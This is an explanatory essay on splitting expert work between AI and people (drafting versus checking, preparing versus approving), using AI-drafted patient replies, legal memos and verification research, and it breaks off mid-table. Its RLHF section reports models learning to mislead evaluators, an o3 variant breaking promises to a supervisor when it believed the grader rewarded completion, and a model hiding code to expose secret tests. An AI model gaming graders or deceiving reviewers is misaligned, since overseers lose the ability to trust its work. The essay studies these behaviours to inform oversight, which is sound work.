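# Dividing expert work between AI and people: generation and verification, preparation and approval

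## How expert work divides into producing, checking and approving

Experts such as doctors, lawyers and engineers spend part of their time producing work (a letter, a diagnosis, a calculation) and part of it judging work other people have produced. Organisations that adopt artificial intelligence (AI) often have the AI system produce the work and a person check it, or have the system prepare a decision and a person authorise it. Human oversight of AI rests largely on these two divisions of labour. They are easy to confuse because the same person often checks and authorises within the same minute.

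A doctor's inbox shows both. *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026) reported that the number of messages patients wrote to their doctors through the electronic health record rose 153% between 2020 and 2025. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 trial of software that drafts the replies at UC San Diego Health, a university health system in California. The software handled four types of message (refills, test results, paperwork and general questions) and usually had a draft ready in under a minute. The doctor read the message and the draft, pressed either "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply", made any edits, and sent the reply under their own name. By default, the software added a line at the end stating that part of the message "was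 generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" that doctor.

One patient wrote to a doctor that their knee was better but their elbow hurt. The AI-drafted reply suggested that an x-ray or a referral for physical therapy might be necessary. The doctor kept the opening sentence about the knee and rewrote the rest, explaining that without a fall or a blow, an x-ray was unlikely to show much, and that the patient should come in for an examination first. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found that doctors in live pilots made little use of the drafts and nearly always edited them before sending.

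### Generation and verification

Generation means producing a first version of an output, in this case the draft reply. Verification means judging whether an output is correct and fit for use, and the person who does it is the reviewer. Gan (2026) makes almost the same distinction in *Execution and Evaluation*, using the two terms in the title. Gan scored all 19,265 task statements in O\*NET, a database of occupations, for how far each consists of execution. On a sample of 200, the scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of four human coders' scores, though the coders disagreed a good deal. Some of that disagreement is probably unavoidable, because the same act can count as either execution or evaluation depending on which output is being considered. Gan counts diagnosing as evaluation, since it judges a patient's condition, but a diagnosis is also an output that a second doctor can check.

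Verification also varies in depth. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) contrasts early checks, which catch obvious errors, with deeper and more demanding ones, such as recomputing a result, comparing it with outside sources or consulting a specialist. Reading the elbow reply for tone and plain mistakes takes seconds. Opening the chart to see whether the patient has had a recent fall takes longer, and examining the elbow requires an appointment. All of these are verification, so saying only that a doctor "reviewed" a draft leaves it largely unclear how thoroughly they checked it.

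AI can also verify answers. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, study workflows in which one AI component proposes an answer and another scores it. If the score is too low, the first component tries again, up to a set number of rounds. The workflow releases an answer that passes, and if none does, it sends the task to a human expert. The automated verifier may still accept a bad answer, such as one about a company's accounts that uses the wrong reporting year. Cho and Sun therefore measure quality by the expert's judgement and use it to decide which scores to trust.

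### Preparation and approval

Preparation means assembling the facts, options and recommendation that someone else will use to decide. Approval means authorising the prepared decision or action, and so taking responsibility for it. A reviewer who also authorises is an approver.

Another message from the San Diego pilot illustrates this pair better than the elbow example. A patient who had lost weight on a prescription drug mentioned that the pharmacy had a 1.75 mg dose available. The draft reply included an offer to prescribe that dose and a recommendation to discuss the change at an appointment. The doctor removed the offer and instead asked what the patient thought about a fairly high dose with a risk of side effects. The draft also included a promise to check the patient's records for any further tests. The doctor checked and wrote that none seemed necessary. The doctor was reviewing actions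 as well as wording, because sending the draft would have committed the doctor to both the new prescription and the records check.

Suppose a nurse without prescribing rights reads that draft first, compares it with the chart and finds nothing wrong. The nurse has verified it but still cannot authorise the new dose. A doctor who is forty messages behind and sends a draft unread has approved the reply and is responsible for it, although nobody has verified it. The statement of review at the end of a reply doesn't show whether anyone checked it. The elbow draft reproduced by Tai-Seale and colleagues already ended with such a statement before the doctor had edited it.

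*Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a study of software development with AI coding agents, separates two questions that governance frameworks tend to place on one scale: whether a mechanism holds work back until it is checked, and whether a person does the checking. The study also examined the audit log of GitHub, where programmers store and review code. The fields listed for a submitted review don't include one for what the approver assessed. Similarly, a reply in the doctor's inbox cannot go out until a person clicks, but nothing makes that person read it.

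Official guidance in medicine mostly treats checking and authorising as a single act. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents that bear on AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Thirteen dealt with scribes directly. Their strongest point of agreement was that a note remains provisional until a clinician reviews or authenticates it. Atiku calls this a "drafting fiction" because the duty to check is clear, but the method of checking and the time for it mostly are not. Ontario's privacy commissioner goes further than most and requires scribe software to flag unreviewed text and block its disclosure until someone reviews it. A clinician could presumably still clear the flag without reading the note.

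Being responsible for the work can still lead people to check it. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) reports that three physicians rated AI drafts for 24 cases as about equal to their own writing, but verified the drafts in full because they could not delegate clinical responsibility. A trial with three physicians is weak evidence of how physicians would work in a busy clinic.

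### Older accounts of the same splits

Economists described divisions like these long before AI could draft anything. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, split decisions in organisations into four steps:

- initiation, which is generating proposals;
- ratification, which is choosing the proposals to carry out;
- implementation, which is carrying them out;
- monitoring, which is measuring the performance of those who decide and rewarding them accordingly.

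Fama and Jensen grouped initiating and implementing decisions as "decision management" because the same people usually do both. They grouped ratifying and monitoring decisions as "decision control". They hypothesised that organisations separate management from control when managers bear little of the financial effect of their decisions. A manager who spends shareholders' money may propose what suits the manager, so someone else has to ratify the proposal. On a smaller scale, auditors recommend that an employee who sends out bills should not also record the payments.

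In medical and legal partnerships, Fama and Jensen observed, the same professionals both manage and control decisions on individual cases, because the knowledge that matters concerns a particular client and is hard to pass on. In place of separate control, the partners share the profits and the liability, which gives them a reason to watch one another. With AI drafting, the software initiates the reply and the doctor ratifies it. The software bears none of the consequences, so by Fama and Jensen's logic control should be separate, but whoever exercises it still needs knowledge of the patient. A doctor who knows the patient can judge the draft independently, but a stand-in covering a colleague's inbox may know little beyond what the draft contains, and then has formal authority over the reply without much real authority. Fama and Jensen's theory also concerns self-interest, whereas the faults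 in a draft reply are mostly plain mistakes. Having a ratifier with no stake in a proposal gives some protection against self-dealing, but the ratifier also has to be able to recognise mistakes in order to stop them.

The engineering paper *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Earlier scales had placed a whole system at one point between manual and automatic. Separating the stages lets a designer automate the gathering almost completely and leave the choice to a person. The draft reply about the elbow suggested an x-ray, which belongs to the third stage, choosing an action. Tai-Seale and colleagues note that clinical advice was outside the draft's scope, so it seems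 nobody had decided to automate that stage.

The table below places the message example in both schemes.

| What happens to the message | Division of work | Step in an organisation's decision | Stage of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software takes in the message and any available records | Preparation | Initiation | Gathering |
| Software identifies the patient's concerns | Preparation | Initiation | Analysing |
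| Software writes a reply that proposes a next step | Generation and preparation | Initiation | Choosing (as a proposal) |
| Doctor compares the draft with the chart | Verification | Part of ratification, if it happens | No stage of its own |
| Doctor decides to send the reply | Approval | Ratification | Choosing (finally) |
| The reply reaches the patient | Carrying out the approved action | Implementation | Acting |
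| A colleague later examines a sample of sent replies | Verification after the fact | Monitoring | No stage of its own |

Neither scheme treats verification as a separate step. Ratification means choosing among proposals, which a person can do with or without checking them. Monitoring has become more important as AI agents (systems that carry out many steps by themselves) take on longer tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at defined points, through a mixture of approval checkpoints, monitoring and batch review. In Fama and Jensen's terms, that moves some of the human effort from ratification to monitoring.

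### Human feedback in training

People verify AI outputs during training, well before any doctor sees a draft. They rate outputs or choose between them, and developers use this feedback as part of training to make the preferred kind of output more likely. In a common version, developers first train a second model on these choices to predict which output a person would prefer. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

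The raters judge replies they did not write, using only the text, their own knowledge and whatever they look up, and the model is not penalized for faults they miss. Of the two replies about the elbow, one raises the possibility of an x-ray and the other advises against it for now. A rater who does not know that an x-ray is unlikely to show much without an injury may well prefer the first reply because it is more obliging, and the model then learns to offer x-rays. A careless rating can affect more patients than a careless check in the inbox, which affects only one, because the rating can influence every later draft.

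*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) argues that when people can no longer evaluate AI outputs well, their feedback may reward answers that only look good. In the study, online workers judged the factual accuracy of sentences from 1,918 AI responses. They could research each sentence, and were right 75.1% of the time on average. The researchers had selected them for general competence rather than fact-checking skill, so specialists might do better.

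Users' everyday approvals can also become training data. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three traditions. In aviation the person prevents harm, in autonomous weapons the person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the person's responses train the system. A user of an AI agent may now do all three with one click. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers count approvals as successes, a tired user's quick approvals will train the agent to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which invite more quick approvals. They describe this loop as a possibility and do not measure it. In email, the equivalent would be a vendor that counts every draft sent unchanged as a good one.

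### Counting catches and misses

We can measure how well a reviewer performs by counting the faulty drafts they catch and the good drafts they reject. For example, a doctor might review 100 drafts, 10 of which contain a fault that matters, and catch 6 of those 10 but also reject 5 drafts that were fine.

| | Doctor rejects | Doctor accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 6 | 4 | 10 |
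| Correct drafts | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 11 | 89 | 100 |

The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer detects, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. A false alarm is a correct output that the reviewer rejects, here 5 of the 90 correct drafts, or about 6%. Neither figure is enough alone, because a doctor could catch every fault by rejecting everything or avoid all false alarms by accepting everything. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute, because the doctor in the table judges 91 of the 100 drafts correctly, only one more than a doctor who accepted them all unread.

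The balance also changes as drafts improve. If only 10 drafts in 1,000 were faulty, the same doctor, with the same two rates, would stop 6 faulty drafts and 55 good ones. About nine in ten rejections would be mistaken, and the doctor might reasonably wonder whether checking was worth doing.

The 60% figure is invented and probably too high. In one experiment, reported in the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians missed two thirds of erroneous drafts on average. Real figures are hard to obtain because someone other than the reviewer has to know which drafts are faulty. Cho and Sun define quality by the expert's verdict, which suits their purpose but means that the expert cannot, by definition, miss an error. Researchers can measure a catch rate by planting errors in the drafts. A clinic that does not do this sees its 11 rejections but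 learns of the 4 misses only if a patient complains or is harmed, or if someone rechecks a sample that includes them.

One cause of misses is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. The elbow draft stated that no test results were available, and a doctor who passes that on without opening the results has skipped the check. So has a doctor who concludes that there is no drug interaction because a draft doesn't warn of one. Mitchell and colleagues also describe anchoring, in which people agree more readily with a suggestion they see before forming their own view. The San Diego software made this likely, because it apparently held each message back for up to four minutes so that the draft could appear with it.

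To establish automation bias, researchers have to compare doctors on similar cases with and without an AI draft, and look for errors they make only when the draft is there. A count of misses is not enough by itself, because the doctor may have been in a hurry or may not have known the medicine.

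## Is checking easier than producing?

Having AI write a draft and a person check it saves work only if checking takes less time or skill than writing, and it is safe only if the check catches the faults that matter. Supporters of this arrangement often argue that verification is easier than generation, which is obviously true for some tasks. A sudoku, one of the examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid by reading along its rows, columns and boxes. It is less obvious that a doctor's letter or a legal opinion is easier to check than to write.

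### The argument and its assumptions

The argument that people can oversee work they could not do themselves depends on three assumptions:

- A person can recognise a good output without being able to produce it.
- The errors that matter show in the output, or in the evidence that comes with it.
- Developers have not trained the producer merely to look right.

An early paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), assumed that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior", where "easier" could mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights. If so, people can train an AI system by judging its results, even on tasks they cannot do themselves. The paper also proposed using systems trained this way to help people judge the next, more capable system, and repeating the process. Paul Christiano, an AI safety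 researcher who had already trained agents on people's choices between examples of behaviour, developed a related scheme. In it, a person passes parts of a question to AI systems, which pass smaller parts to further AI systems. Both schemes fail if nobody can judge the work that comes back.

Leike and colleagues acknowledged that yes-or-no questions are an exception to the claim that checking is easier than producing. An AI system can easily answer "yes", but a reviewer who sees only that word has to work out the answer from scratch. They expected checking to be easier again once the user also asked for an explanation, because judging an explanation is usually easier than writing one. That seems right when a colleague explains how they reached an answer, but it is more doubtful when the explanation is written to win approval.

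Experiments in which one AI model checks another somewhat support the idea that a checker need not match the producer's ability. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second language model read the first model's answer and measured how improbable it rated the words. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, this signal ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one about 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing. That result did not depend on how much more capable the second model was, though a stronger checker did help on open-ended trivia questions. The models were small by current standards, and 73% is far from a reliable check.

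### Wentworth's objection and the replies

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the argument fails for most real work (Wentworth 2024, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*). He writes that if he researched any object in his house in depth, he would usually find faults that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He did not notice them when he bought the object, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix them. He expects the same problem when people delegate AI safety research to AI, because they do not know what to look for.

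Wentworth's other examples concern information the reviewer lacks. A reader of a biology paper can look for signs of manipulated statistics, but can rarely tell from the paper alone whether its result is correct. Someone who outsources part of an app could use formal verification, in which software proves that code meets a precise specification, but he argues that writing the specification takes at least as much work as writing the code. In a third example, a hundred workers each make one part of a product that fails at launch, and the worker who made a particular connector cannot tell, even afterwards, whether the connector caused the failure.

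The objection also has a mathematical version. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops. The writer can stick to kinds of program they understand, while the checker has to handle any program they are given.

The usual reply is that a reviewer can send back anything they cannot follow. If it is unclear whether a program stops, for example, the reviewer can ask for a simpler one. But this does not catch wrong outputs that the reviewer confidently accepts. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* made this distinction and guessed that such cases are rare when the reviewer is good. That guess needs testing, and the experiments on AI trained for human approval are not encouraging.

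Another reply is that Wentworth has refuted a different claim. Someone who overlooks a fault in a fridge still finds it far easier to choose a fridge than to build one, so checking can be easier than producing without being easy. This is correct, but it helps oversight less than it might seem to. An organisation can judge whether delegation saves work by comparing the effort of checking with the effort of producing, but to judge whether the released work is safe, it needs to know what share of faults its checkers catch. A lawyer might check an AI-drafted lease in an hour instead of spending a day writing one, and still miss half of the harmful clauses.

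Jan Leike argues in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are not very good at finding bugs in a large body of code, but can judge much more easily whether a possible bug flagged by another AI model is real. The reviewer then only has to confirm bugs instead of searching for them, but still does not know whether the model missed any.

### Certificates

Some outputs come with a certificate, which is evidence that lets someone quickly confirm they are correct. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives an example. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and announces only the product, finding the two primes is practically impossible. But anyone who is given the primes can confirm the answer in a split second by multiplying them.

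A timetable works in the same way. Suppose a college has to schedule five exams, A to E, over three days, with one session a day. Some students take both A and B, some B and C, some C and D, some D and E, and some E and A. An AI system proposes A and C on Monday, B and D on Tuesday, and E on Wednesday. However long the system took to find this timetable, a person can check it in five lines:

| Exams with students in common | Proposed days | Clash? |
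|---|---|---|
| A and B | Monday and Tuesday | No |
| B and C | Tuesday and Monday | No |
| C and D | Monday and Tuesday | No |
| D and E | Tuesday and Wednesday | No |
| E and A | Wednesday and Monday | No |

The table proves the timetable right only if the left-hand column is complete. If a student takes both A and C but the college left that pair off the list, the timetable passes the check even though the student has two exams at once on Monday. The list of pairs is part of the specification (the statement of what the output must satisfy), and someone has to check it separately against the enrolment records.

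Now suppose the college asks for a two-day timetable and the system answers that none exists. The college has no timetable to inspect, but a short argument can prove this answer. If A is on Monday, B must be on Tuesday, C on Monday, D on Tuesday and E on Monday, but E clashes with A. Starting with A on Tuesday only swaps the days. Whenever a two-day timetable is impossible, an odd number of exams form a ring of clashes like this one, so a short proof is always available.

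With three or more days, nobody knows a comparable proof that works in every case. Some cases are easy, since eleven exams that all clash with one another cannot fit into ten sessions. But many impossible timetables contain no such group, and forty exams can go into ten sessions in 10^40 ways, far too many to try one by one. Timetabling belongs to NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that "no" answers to problems like timetabling do not always have short certificates.

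It is much easier to show that a particular proposal is wrong, because one clash is enough. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) used a similar problem to test AI systems that look for errors. A model had to assign "true" or "false" to a set of variables to satisfy a list of conditions, and a single unsatisfied condition proved its answer wrong.

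### Claims that something does not exist

Experts often claim that something does not exist. If an AI system cites a case that supports a client's position, a lawyer can check the citation by reading the case. If the system reports that no contrary precedent exists, the lawyer can't confirm this by reading any number of irrelevant cases, though a single contrary case would refute it. A record of the system's searches helps, but the searches may have missed a decision because the court described the issue in different words or because the database doesn't include it.

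How hard it is to check that something is absent depends largely on how much there is to search. A doctor can check the elbow draft's claim that no test results were available by opening the results page, unless another hospital did the tests. It is harder to check a claim that no precedent exists when that means searching a century of cases from several jurisdictions.

A reviewer can often ask for a narrower claim that comes with evidence they can check. For example, the system could report that four named searches of one database returned 212 cases, none of which rejects the client's argument, instead of claiming that no contrary precedent exists. Another lawyer can repeat the searches and read the cases, but still has to judge whether these were the right searches, which takes knowledge of the field. The client also needs to understand that nobody has checked anything beyond the narrower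 claim.

The same difficulty affects outputs that look easier to check. Cho and Sun note that passing many tests does not establish that a program works in untested cases. *Asymmetry of verification* gives the example of a website that takes a team years to build but that anyone can quickly see is working. However, loading a few pages doesn't show a visitor whether the site leaks passwords. Similarly, anyone who says a summary "covers everything important" is also claiming that nothing important is missing, which is one reason omissions are hard to catch.

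### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A mathematical proof can show that something is absent even across infinitely many cases. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, rules out zeros of a certain function anywhere except in specified places, and no amount of searching could have confirmed it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

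Cho and Sun note that verifying a proposed proof can take substantial mathematical work. People could hardly have checked the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis line by line, because reading one line per second without a break would take more than six months, so a computer checked it. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein used further computer checks to confirm both that proof and a 76,000-line version posted a few days later.

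People still had to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number *s*. It states that whenever the function equals zero, either *s* is one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, or its real part is exactly 1/2. The familiar formula for the function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, but this sum works only when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and the function has no zeros there. If someone formalised the hypothesis for that region alone, the statement would be trivially true, because there would be no zeros for it to describe. Lean would accept a short, valid proof of it, but mathematicians would learn nothing new from it.

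To rule out such a mistake, a person has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which are far shorter than the proof. They also have to confirm that the proof does not rest on extra unproved assumptions, which Lean can list. Mathematicians had the advantage of already agreeing on what the hypothesis says. Even for software libraries that come with machine-checked proofs, someone has to decide what the software should do and write it down precisely, and Wentworth's objection about specifications applies to that step. For most legal opinions or letters to patients, nobody can write a complete formal statement.

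### AI that points out flaws

When no certificate is available, AI can still help reviewers look for flaws. In their main experiment, Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, asked people to criticise summaries of stories and articles. The writers had deliberately planted a subtle flaw in some of the summaries. Reviewers working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time. Reviewers who also saw eight critiques from an AI model found it 45% of the time, so they still missed it more than half the time. The help did not seem to make them careless, since the writers judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for those working alone.

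Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. They also found no clear sign that models' ability to explain flaws in answers was catching up with their ability to detect them. A model's critique may therefore leave out a flaw that the model can detect, and a reviewer who relies on the critique would not learn of it.

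In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to computer code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. Contractors then rated critiques of the code, and the researchers used the ratings to train a critic called CriticGPT. It caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred the AI critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

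McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases lowered its rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The figures are not fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. Even so, some of the training answers rated flawless contained serious faults.

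The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than the critic did alone, but they did not find more real bugs. Jain and colleagues cite this as a case in which the team did no better than the AI alone, though they found that dividing ratings between people and an AI was more accurate than using either alone. The code in these tests was also short, and bugs that people insert by hand differ from the ones that AI systems make.

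*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger reviewer that OpenAI later built into its coding tools. The reviewer could read the whole codebase and run the code. By October 2025, it was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. It found a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed, using a small fraction of the computation it had taken to write the code. That is good evidence that checking can take less computation than producing. But when the researchers reduced the reviewer's computation, its catch rate fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The test also covered only bugs that people had already found.

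Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that interrupts them needlessly. They also warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Such a guarantee would be another claim of absence, and a weaker one because the reviewer is set to let some bugs through. The writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks, so they may miss the same bugs. Gorbett and Jana's results suggest that a model from another developer could catch some of these, even if it were no more capable.

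### Training that rewards looking right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how much reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's approval, leads it to give wrong answers that look right. One of their models answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Another wrote short programs.

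The researchers used two rewards for the questions, one based on people's judgements of answers to this kind of question and one based on general preferences between chatbot replies. They had too few human judgements of programs to do the same, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated human evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The researchers then asked 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, without telling them whether an output came from before or after training. The evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten minutes for each program, and could run the programs on their own tests.

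Approval rose under all three rewards, while correctness barely improved. On questions where the model was wrong both before and after training, evaluators caught far fewer of the errors:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
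| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests, but these programs were harder to read. They had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their tests instead of following the code. In one example, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the model's earlier attempt had passed 58.3% of the full set. On the reading questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. These questions offered two options with explanations attached, the format in which Leike and colleagues had expected checking to become easier again.

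The time limits probably explain some of the effect. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which few people can read in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely on the model's argument more than a careful reviewer would. The study also used small models and only two kinds of task. But when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore came mainly from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

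A model in that experiment did not need any idea of who would judge it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a more deliberate behaviour called reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model adjusts its behaviour to what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. This is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like one that simply does what they want.

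To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what the model believed. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, in a task they could finish only by breaking that promise.

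The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run without safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. In coding tasks where the only conflict was over style, such as single or double quotation marks, the model's tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, though much more clearly on some tasks than others.

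These percentages do not show how often the released o3 would break a promise, because the researchers had implanted the beliefs and the documents themselves seem to have made the early version more honest than usual under both conditions. Newer models show signs of related behaviour, however. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an independent testing organisation, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests.

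The work on AI critics treated the reviewer's limited ability as the main obstacle. Wen and colleagues showed that training can make errors harder to see, and Højmark and colleagues add that good behaviour may depend on what a model expects the grader to reward. If so, a clean record on inspected work is weaker evidence about work that nobody inspects. This matters less when an output comes with a certificate, because a timetable with no clashes or a valid Lean proof is sound whatever reward shaped the system that produced it. A reward-seeking system could still exploit a missing pair in the list of clashes or a badly worded formal statement, so the people relying on the result should make sure the list or statement is checked if the same system wrote it.

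## Which subtasks suit which division

Few pieces of expert work come with a certificate for the whole, but many contain some steps that are easy to check and others that are not. A lawyer can compare a quotation in a memo with the original judgment in a minute. Whether a court would side with the client is a prediction, and the lawyer may wait years to learn if it was right. So the question of whether AI should write legal memos is too broad to answer. For each subtask, an organisation has four main options:

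- AI generates the output and a person verifies it.
- AI prepares a decision and a person approves it.
- A person does the work throughout.
- AI produces the output and it goes out without review.

### Six properties of a subtask

Subtasks with **a certificate or objective test** suit generation by AI and verification by a person. If a computer can run the test, and the test covers everything that matters, the output can often go out without individual review. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, recommends delegating tasks that are well understood and self-contained but reviewing at least a sample of the results, because people who hand over a routine task may start accepting any result. The advice comes from a conceptual paper, not an experiment. Still, sampling takes little effort and may reveal that the test no longer covers new cases.

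**Access to the source material** also favours generate-and-verify. A lawyer who has the contract can check a summary of it. Only someone who was on an unrecorded phone call can check a summary of the call, and that person might as well write it. A reviewer without the source can judge only whether the output sounds plausible, so whoever has the knowledge should usually do the work. Reviewers also have to understand the source. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, point out that an expert may need only minutes to assess a claim that would take a novice days. The same subtask can therefore suit generate-and-verify in one team but not in another.

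Subtasks whose **errors stay local** are better suited to light checking afterwards, or to release without review. If later steps build on the output, a person should verify it before those steps begin. Celik and Al-Hashimi use "verification debt" for checks that are outstanding when someone relies on an output. A speculative idea creates no debt while everyone treats it as provisional, but it does once someone designs an experiment around it. Celik and Al-Hashimi propose "decision gates", where an accountable person either has the outstanding checks done or explicitly accepts the risk. The length of an output is a poor guide to the checking it needs, since a brief answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate.

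Celik and Al-Hashimi offer no data, but a simple calculation illustrates the effect of early checks. Suppose a job has eight steps, each building on the last, and the AI gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The whole job is right 66% of the time. A reviewer who catches 60% of the faults after each step, and has them fixed, raises that to 85%. A single check at the end with the same catch rate would do about as well, at 87%. The case for early checks therefore depends on whether faults are harder to spot or repair once other work rests on them. Both seem likely in a legal argument or a financial model.

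**An agreed specification** means that two competent reviewers would accept and reject the same outputs. *The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)* (Gren and Dobslaw, 2026) reports, from experience building AI systems for companies, that checking often revealed senior experts' differing interpretations of their own organisation's policy. When experts differ like this, the verdict on an output depends on who reviews it. Prepare-and-approve works better in these cases. The AI sets out the competing interpretations, and someone with authority chooses between them. That choice becomes part of the specification, so later outputs of the same kind can go to ordinary verification.

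**Reversibility** favours releasing work without review, provided someone will notice a mistake in time to undo it. A wrong label on an internal file can usually be corrected in time, but a mistake in a court filing or a payment to a stranger's account usually can't, so a person should approve these first. The approver also needs some way to check the work, because approval without checking does not make an irreversible mistake less likely.

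**Dependence on values or private knowledge** limits what even a very capable AI can do. An AI system might accurately predict how much risk a client would accept for the chance of a better settlement, but the decision still belongs to the client, so the AI can only prepare it. An example of private knowledge is a law firm partner's experience that the opposing lawyer tends to settle in the week before trial. The partner can give this to the system as source material, but if they cannot disclose it or put it into words, they have to do the step that depends on it themselves.

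These properties often conflict. For example, a tax calculation has an objective test, but the payment may be hard to recover. Whether anyone can verify the output depends on the test, the sources and the specification. Reversibility and values determine whether someone should authorise it. The check should come earlier when errors can spread further.

The hardest subtasks are those that nobody can verify or undo. Adding an approver to one of these mostly gives the organisation someone to blame. The organisation would do better to narrow the output to something a person can check, or to have a qualified person do the work independently and compare the results. If neither is possible, it may be wiser not to act.

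### A legal memo in eight steps

Suppose a bakery chain wants to end its contract with a flour supplier that has delivered late four times in six months. The contract has 30 months left and lets either side end it if the other commits a "material breach", a serious failure to do what it promised. If the chain ends the contract and a court later decides the late deliveries were not serious enough, the chain may have to pay the supplier's lost profits. The chain's law firm could divide the work on a memo as follows.

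| Step | Who produces | Who checks | Against what | Who authorises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Interview the client | Lawyer | Client | The client's own knowledge of events | Nobody |
| 2. List the delivery dates and relevant clauses | AI | Paralegal | Delivery records and contract | Nobody |
| 3. Frame the legal question | AI suggests, lawyer writes | Second lawyer | The client's aim and the facts so far | Lawyer in charge |
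| 4. Find relevant cases | AI, with a record of its searches | Junior lawyer | The judgments, and a repeat of the searches | Nobody |
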